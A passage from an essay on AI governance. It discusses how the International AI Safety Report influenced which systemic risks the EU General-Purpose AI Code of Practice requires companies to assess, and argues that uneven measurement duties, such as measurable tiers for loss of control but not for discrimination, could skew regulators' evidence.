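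The *International AI Safety Report* also had some influence on which risks the Code says companies should assess. In the second draft, published on 19 December 2024 according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the chairs listed the considerations they had used to select systemic risks. One was whether "major international frameworks and guidance" sufficiently recognised a risk. The report's interim edition was one of the four examples they gave.

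The Code's use of the report is only modest evidence for the value of the categories. The Code's chairs used the report to see which risks were widely recognised, but they did not adopt its headings. Other documents could have served the same purpose, and recognition was one consideration among several. Bengio was also one of the chairs, so the Code's reference to his report was not an independent endorsement. Appearing in the report also did not guarantee a risk a place on the final list, since the interim edition covered bias but discrimination was removed from the specified risks.

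The drafters of the Code had already treated a risk's inclusion in the report as one reason to impose duties on companies when the 2026 edition stated that including a risk does not imply that governments should act on it. Sceptics who agreed to list loss of control because they thought a list commits nobody to anything may therefore have helped to make it a regulated risk.

Sceptics may not regret this, since Kapoor and Narayanan support audits and disclosure, and tests could show that a danger is exaggerated. It is worse for people whose concerns are missing from the list. Companies that sign the Code must set measurable tiers for loss of control. They need criteria for discrimination only if they first identify it as a systemic risk of their model, and those criteria don't have to be measurable tiers. Companies may therefore produce much better evidence about the specified risks than about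 the rest, and regulators who later compare the two could wrongly conclude that the risks with few measurements cause no harm.
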